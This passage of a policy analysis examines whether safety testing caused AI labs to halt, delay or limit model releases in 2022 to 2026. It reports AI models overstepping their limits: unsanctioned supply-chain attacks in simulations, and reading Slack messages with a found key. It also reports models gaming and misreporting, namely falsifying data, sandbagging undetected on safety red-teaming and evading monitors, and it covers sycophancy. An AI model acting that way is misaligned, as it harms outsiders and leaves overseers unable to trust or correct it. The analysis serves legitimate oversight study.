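The stated reasons also differ. Anthropic paused general release because it had found a specific weakness in its filters. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the pretraining delay (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). He described the delay as a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

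The pause in releases is meant to end when the classifiers are good enough. But Anthropic sets that standard and decides when it has met it, and outsiders cannot tell from the announcement how far short the classifiers fell. The pretraining delay has an end date but no published test. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the company could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

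The measures came at an awkward time commercially. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November after raising $81 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering. Less than two weeks later, it told its new shareholders that it would hold back products. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could still sell Claude Fable 5.2, but the pause in releases could cost more in the short term, since the company has already paid to train the models it is not selling.

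In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls Dario Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks much more is necessary. He argues that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slower development. He says a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement, because America's lead over China is much shorter. Amodei maintains that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

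## Releases that went ahead with short testing or open warnings

Labs have also released models after hurried tests or despite the doubts of their own testers. Companies rarely announce such decisions, so much of the evidence comes from former employees, board members and anonymous sources. OpenAI is a partial exception, as it published a frank review of one bad launch and an outside evaluator's warning about another model on the day of that model's release.

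### Microsoft's test in India, 2022

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most capable models. Microsoft said in 2023 that the companies would review any model above agreed capability thresholds before its first release or its use in a product, and that they had done so with GPT-4.

But GPT-4 had reached the public before the board approved it. In late 2022, months before OpenAI launched the model, Microsoft tested it on Bing users in India. The users did not know which model they were talking to, and OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. It is unclear why Microsoft bypassed the board.

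Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, was already misbehaving in India in November 2022. Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group in February 2023. Sydney soon told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns, because the problems tended to start in long ones. It is not known whether the people who approved the February launch had seen the complaints from India.

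Microsoft's specialists tested Bing Chat by attacking it in weekly rounds, and its vice chairman, Brad Smith, said the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before release (Semafor). But OpenAI thought Microsoft was moving too fast and warned it that reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023).

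OpenAI's directors learned of the India test by accident. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the New Yorker's account, in which an employee took the board member Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it. He had also told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, another director, later found that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, lists both episodes among the reasons the board came to distrust him before dismissing him in November 2023.

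Microsoft changed its account under pressure. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, said that some staff suspected Microsoft of putting an inadequately tested version of GPT-4 into Bing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported at the time that Microsoft denied this. According to Madhyamam, the company later confirmed that it had used GPT-4 in the India test. Its 2023 statement may still be literally true, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the test and before the full launch. But the review was meant to come before a model's first release, so one held after Microsoft had already tried GPT-4 on the public would have come too late.

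### GPT-4o, May 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test its models before release. Before GPT-4o's launch the following spring, some of its safety staff felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that the company's leaders had already chosen a May launch date. OpenAI had also invited employees to a party for GPT-4o before the testing began, according to the Post's story, which the Sun Journal republished.

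OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4 Omni took about a week. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes one source as saying, "We basically failed at the process." Sources told Fortune that staff had nine days, so the two counts may cover slightly different work. A member of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which ran the tests, conceded that the schedule had been tight. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* quotes this person as saying that the company was "rethinking our whole way of doing it".

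OpenAI officially replied that the launch had been stressful for its safety staff but that the company had not cut corners (Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*). This reply is compatible with the sources' account if staff completed every planned test. The sources complained about how little time they had, and did not describe a dangerous result that leaders ignored. A week may be enough to run a fixed list of tests, but it leaves little time to repeat a doubtful test or investigate an unexpected result.

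The party invitations are weaker evidence than the headlines made them seem, since companies plan events around launches and can cancel them. The fixed date is more worrying, because testers who find a problem two days before a launch have to ask for a delay, and they need stronger evidence to get one than if no date had been set.

No known disaster of the kind the tests covered followed the launch, but most shuttle flights with damaged O-rings also ended safely. The US government had no way to check the testing for itself. A White House spokeswoman said the companies had made voluntary commitments and the president expected them to keep their word.

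### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good judgement. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

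OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

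OpenAI's automated evaluations before launch generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of people using the old one. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and several were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

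OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The company therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against its testers' unease. It relied on the numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had used users' approval as part of both training and testing, so a model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well in both. The expert testers had a better chance of noticing the fault because their job was to compare the model's behavior with the company's written rules, which discourage sycophancy.

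OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

On 2 May it announced changes to how it approves launches:

- **Behaviour can block a launch.** Reviewers would formally consider deception, unreliability, invented facts and personality. OpenAI promised to stop a launch over testers' impressions or indirect measurements even when A/B tests looked good.
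- **Sycophancy tests.** These would become part of the review before each release.
- **More weight for hands-on testing.** The views of people who had talked to the model would count for more in the final decision.
- **An optional early trial.** In some cases, volunteers would use a new version and send direct feedback before launch.
- **Better measurement.** OpenAI would improve its automated evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models followed its rules for their behaviour.
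- **Fuller notices.** The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

The first of these changes matters most. The safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch had mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to stop a launch. The sycophantic model harmed people who had no bad intentions, and reviewers had little reason under the old rules to hold it back. Nearly 17 months later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a test for deception.

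### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

The warning about GPT-6 Astra came from the UK AI Security Institute, which had recently had a serious accident of its own. In July 2026 it found that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the test's 122 runs. The institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

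The institute then built a simulation to test how readily other models would do the same (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). A language model wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent had to solve a difficult hacking challenge against a specified target. Most began with a summary of many hours of failed attempts, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the computers and people the agent dealt with, so its actions could not affect real systems. The researchers ran each scenario five times.

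The testers wanted to know if the agent would go outside the challenge and carry out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the target depends on. In the worst runs, Astra did this even though the instructions didn't suggest it. It picked an open-source project outside the exercise, created a false identity and tried to persuade the project's maintainer to accept harmful code.

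Astra reached this last stage in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended early because the agent ran out of time, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

Astra completed far fewer attacks when its instructions were clearer. On the ten scenarios most likely to provoke the behaviour, it completed attacks in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. On the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as approval.

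**What OpenAI knew at launch.** AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, says that the testing took place before Astra's public release. OpenAI had an early version of the results by launch day, 3 September, because it printed them in the system card. Those results showed these attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in two of 500 when the instructions were clearer. Gooding (2026) wrote about the finding the next day in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

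The 29% figure came from a later, more realistic version of the simulation. The system card described follow-up experiments as still under way, so OpenAI may not have had the higher figure when it decided to launch. The card's summary of the institute's findings also gave no rates for older models, so readers could learn that Astra sometimes attacked outsiders but not that it did so more often than its predecessor.

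OpenAI's main argument for release was that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the tests in the card supported that claim. In the table below, lower is better.

| What the model did in the test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a decoy outside its assigned target during very hard hacking problems | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or a refusal of access | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
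| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack | UK AISI | 6% | 29% |

In both the first and last tests, a model faced a very hard hacking problem and could cheat by attacking something outside it, but the two models ranked in opposite orders. OpenAI's decoys were inside the test system, whereas the institute's targets appeared to belong to strangers on the internet. Astra may have learned to leave one kind of target alone without learning the general rule. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its test covered only two planted services and gave limited evidence about other tasks. On 9 September it added a broader caution that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model reliable elsewhere.

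OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents. In 34 of them, about one in 1,600, Astra did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for Sol. One user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a secret key and used it to read Slack messages without permission. These were ordinary tasks, so they are a better guide to daily use than the institute's scenarios, which researchers wrote to provoke attacks.

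The institute got the 29% result with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers turned off, to see what the model would attempt by itself. It thinks the classifiers, which are on in the public version, would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. The result is therefore better evidence of what Astra is inclined to do than of how dangerous the finished product is.

Astra also often suspected that its surroundings were simulated. It pointed out real mistakes in the simulation, and sometimes gave them as a reason for attacking. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. If it had attacked only targets it knew to be fake, it would be much less dangerous than the rate implies. It also invented some of its evidence. In one run it claimed that a file's fingerprint was fake because it had 63 characters, when it had the correct 64. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's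 alignment red team, said the behaviour was concerning because the model "still attacks, including targets it stated were real", according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

The attack rate rose between the two versions of the test, which is some evidence for the same conclusion. If Astra attacked mainly because it could tell the crude simulation wasn't real, the more realistic version should have produced fewer attacks. This is only suggestive, because the researchers had changed other things too and the two percentages may not count exactly the same actions.

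OpenAI also disclosed in the same card that Astra's chain of thought had become less useful for catching misbehaviour. When instructed to, the model could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without its monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI released it anyway, saying it was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. The company regards good alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer.

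Two months later, part of this problem appeared without anyone instructing the model to cause it. OpenAI found that Astra was quietly doing worse work on some safety research, including red-teaming, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). The UK institute had looked for sabotage of safety research before launch and found none. This is a stronger criticism of the release than the simulated attacks, because it happened in real work and the extra layer of protection failed. OpenAI did at least look for the fault and publish it.

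### How long labs test

The time testers get before a launch appears to have fallen sharply since GPT-4. In 2025, people who had tested OpenAI's models said the company had cut testing from months to days. One of them blamed growing demand, which made the company want to release its models faster, and called the change "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster", according to Windows Central.

| Model | Time reported | What the figure covers |
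|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Up to six months | Testers' access before launch |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About a week, or nine days | OpenAI's own safety tests |
| OpenAI's new models in 2025 | Days | Staff and outside testers |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Three days | Apollo Research's tests |

These figures overstate the decline because they do not all measure the same thing. Apollo was only one of Astra's outside testers, and OpenAI's own tests had begun by 7 August, almost four weeks before the launch. No lab regularly publishes how long it tests each model, so outsiders cannot compile comparable figures over time.

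Testers can also do far more in a day than they could in 2022. Many of GPT-4's red-teamers typed their attacks by hand, while Apollo ran a single research scenario 30,000 times in its three days with Astra. A lab can fairly argue that the number and quality of its tests matter more than how long the testing lasts.

Some parts of safety testing don't get much faster with more computing power. Apollo could see Astra's chain of thought on only two of its three days of testing. The model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. To learn how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, researchers would have had to build more convincing scenarios and start again. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time.

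The UK institute rebuilt its simulation. Its researchers found the errors that had revealed the first version to be a simulation, gave the simulator better tools and more chances to correct itself, and improved how they searched the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion. They published the results 25 days after Astra went on sale.

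## Whether safety practices caused these decisions

A safety practice caused a release decision if the lab would have decided differently without it. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have decided in September 2026 without its deception test, so any answer is a judgement based on what the lab knew and what else it stood to gain or lose.

A safety practice can stop a launch, delay it, limit who gets the model, or lead the lab to change the model before release. Stopped launches attract the most attention, but fixing a fault before anyone outside the lab hears of it may prevent just as much harm.

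| Effect | Clearest case | What probably made the difference | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a launch | GPT-6.1 Astra | Two tests of the model's behaviour | Staff might have noticed the same faults in ordinary use |
| Delaying a launch | Anthropic's pause in November 2026 | Weaknesses in its misuse classifiers | Outsiders can't tell how weak they were |
| Limiting access | Claude Mythos Preview | Tests of hacking skill | The restriction also advertised the model's power |
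| Changing the model | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's own tests and Apollo's warning | Anthropic might have fixed the fault without Apollo |

The best evidence that tests matter comes from comparing two of OpenAI's decisions. In April 2025 it had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the GPT-4o update although some testers felt vaguely uneasy about it. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model's test scores came out worse than its predecessor's. But other things had changed too. OpenAI had rewritten its approval rules, its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and it had a new flagship to sell instead.

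Model cards are less likely to have caused these decisions. Labs usually publish them on launch day or later, and none of the four decisions in the table began with one. The prospect of publishing a card may still influence a decision. If OpenAI had launched GPT-6.1 Astra, readers would have expected a card showing that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

The effect of safety teams is hard to separate from the effect of tests, because the teams design and run most of the tests. Written thresholds explain less of these decisions than one might expect. Most of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults fell outside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally nine months before it paused. In both cases senior people made the decision at their own discretion and could have chosen to launch.

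### Other reasons to hold a model back

GPT-6.1 Astra may simply have been a bad product. Few companies would want an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it has done. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, makes a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He finds it peculiar to debate this case, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

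GPT-6.1 Astra might have scored well on ordinary measures of quality, though. Gangwar describes it as a likely major improvement at working without human help, and an agent that ignores limits may finish more tasks. Users had also rated the sycophantic GPT-4o well. A lab that looked only at task scores and user approval could have launched GPT-6.1 Astra, which is a reason to think the behavioural tests mattered.

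Cost and computing limits do little to explain the cancellation. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, so canceling the release saved only the cost of running it and gave up the revenue. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 seven weeks later, which suggests it had the computing capacity to serve a new model.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is easier to explain this way. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. That is possible, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that the delay covers pretraining and not all research. But Anthropic is also moving technical staff into safeguards work, which a natural gap between training runs wouldn't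 require. Another commenter argued that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

**Legal exposure.** A company that releases a model after its own tests reveal deception gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew about the fault. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. It appeared two months after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, though, and OpenAI's head of safety systems gave test results as the reason for the cancellation. Her explanation doesn't rule out fear of a lawsuit, since companies seldom announce that fear. Test results and legal fear can also both contribute to a decision, because the tests create a record of what the company knew.

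There is no evidence that anyone in government asked for either halt. Political explanations for the halts rest on their timing. News of OpenAI's cancellation broke the day before the company's president signed the White House accord, and a LessWrong commenter noted that Anthropic's delay would end at about the time the new Congress takes its seats.

Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list many risks in a prospectus to protect themselves, so the warning is only modest evidence that Anthropic expected a backlash. It does count against the idea that the company was cautious to please the administration. The government clearly did cause one limit, the restrictions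 on Claude Fable 5, because it ordered them.

### The charge that halts are marketing

Halting a model can make a company look responsible and the model look powerful. Jackson expected people to accuse OpenAI of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra to excite investors and the public. He replied that many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous. He also pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, and to users promising to switch to Anthropic.

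Users can easily threaten to switch without doing so, and share prices move for many reasons, so the reply is not conclusive. But the news came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company would have benefited far more from presenting a new model than from explaining its absence.

OpenAI did have reason to want the public to see it being careful. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), severe critics of the labs, say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that its agents began breaking loose in May and that the company was not even partly open about this until the end of July. The need to repair its reputation could explain why OpenAI would welcome a halt, but the poor test scores better explain why it halted this particular model.

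Critics have pressed the charge hardest against Anthropic. MIT Technology Review called the company's public messaging a master class in narrative capture, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and has quietly weakened its safety pledges.

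The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the statement. According to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the statement's more specific charges are that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster.

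The charge about the pledges is largely right, although "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic announced in February that it was dropping the promise and gave its reasons, but it left many smaller changes out of its summary. Some of the critics have ties to a competitor. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, and one of xAI's co-founders signed. Those ties can't explain why so many mathematicians and philosophers signed too.

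Amodei defended the company's record more generally on 30 November. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he admitted to "many mistakes" but repeated his claim that Anthropic has made commercial sacrifices for its mission. He described the strategy as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and market forces push other companies to adopt them.

Hiring may allow one lab's safety practices to affect another lab's decisions. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic is at the same time encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

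Anthropic announced its pauses 11 days after its share sale, which was poor timing if it wanted them to attract buyers. It may instead have been addressing the safety movement that helped create it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is losing allies there. A pause might win some of them back, but it would also keep products off the market.

### Counting the launches that labs stopped

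Outsiders know about Apollo's warning over Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic chose to publish it. If a lab drops a model before naming it, or spends an extra month retraining one, the public may not notice. Labs also have reason to hide a halt that reveals an embarrassing failure. Tests can work without causing a halt, because engineers who know a test is coming may fix faults beforehand.

A rough count of launches still gives some sense of scale. The table below covers flagship models, leaves out small, specialised and open-weight ones, and probably misses a few launches.

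| Lab | 2025 | 2026, to early December | Launches | Known halts and broad limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.2 | 10 | GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable and Mythos 5, Fable and Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Fable and Mythos 5.2 | 13 | Mythos Preview limited to partners; general release of new frontier models paused |
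| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 | 4 | None known |

Of 28 known candidate models, the labs launched 27 and cancelled one, or about 4%. Including Mythos Preview, and counting Anthropic's current pause as one more model, gives three cases out of 29, or about 10%. At least four other launches limited some abilities to vetted users: GPT-6 Astra and the three numbered versions of Mythos. Including these four raises the share to 24%.

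All of these cases date from 2026. Labs sometimes delayed models in 2025. For example, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July to run more safety tests and released it in August. The increase could mean that models became more dangerous, tests improved or the public was watching more closely.

The ratio can't show whether the labs stopped the right models. Stopping 4% of the candidates would be far too little if a fifth of them were unfit for release. A lab will have few halts if it repairs its models early, but also if it ignores its tests.

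Medicine once had a similar problem with unreported failures. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%.

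Turner could count the failures because companies had to tell the FDA about their trials in advance. Since 2007, US law has also required companies to list most drug trials beyond the earliest stage in a public database within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must later post the results, whether or not the drug worked. But Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41% of the trials due to report had done so on time.

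AI labs could keep a similar register. Before testing a candidate model, a lab would record which tests it planned and what scores it required. It would later record whether it had launched, changed, limited or dropped the model. Labs produce many intermediate versions during training, so they would need to agree on when to register one, such as when staff first use it widely. The register would show how often bad results were followed by a halted launch and how often by a release, though it would not prove why a lab stopped a launch.

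### What a six-week delay achieves

A lab can delay a model for genuine safety reasons and still have little effect on the pace of AI. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The result is so small because the model assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The result also depends on a forecast of very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. They rely partly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice the historical rate, although METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to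 3.

Forecasts of this kind are sensitive to their assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a related model which assumes that AI will improve more slowly at judging whether a research result has real value outside a test. That change moved the forecast arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. The estimate of two to three days is therefore imprecise, but it is still evidence that the delay is short compared with what remains to be done.

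Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using new models for research could matter more, because it would apply to every model that advances the frontier. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) puts the delay to superintelligence at 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so neither independently confirms the other. In both cases, research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

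*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) describes the 14-day wait as almost too inadequate for words. Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 85.

These figures measure only how long dangerous capabilities take to arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postpones those capabilities by only three days.

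### Whether a lab should decide alone

People who welcomed OpenAI's decision often disliked how it was made. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that it was "great news" that companies would stop a release over poor safety tests, but that outsiders needed a way to find out how companies made these decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for governments to set enforceable rules.

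Defenders of voluntary action can point out that OpenAI's gate worked and that nobody had to wait for a new law. Lab staff can also act on a bad result within days, while an outside agency would first have to learn about it.

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks it is negligent to leave such choices to any private company. He worries most about companies that have fallen behind, because they have a strong incentive to rush. Lifland accepts that a government with the power to block releases would make disputed judgements, but he would still trust it more than companies weighing the risks of their own products.

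Even a sincere lab may be reluctant to stop for long. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the example of a lab that puts the chance of AI going well at 80% if it leads and 60% if a rival does. Such a lab would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. The argument is coherent, but competing labs could each believe it about themselves, and they can't all be right.

Outside review would also help establish whether a lab had fixed the problem that caused a halt. Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not remove the underlying fault. An independent evaluator with access to both GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 could check whether the newer model is also more honest in situations OpenAI's tests don't cover.
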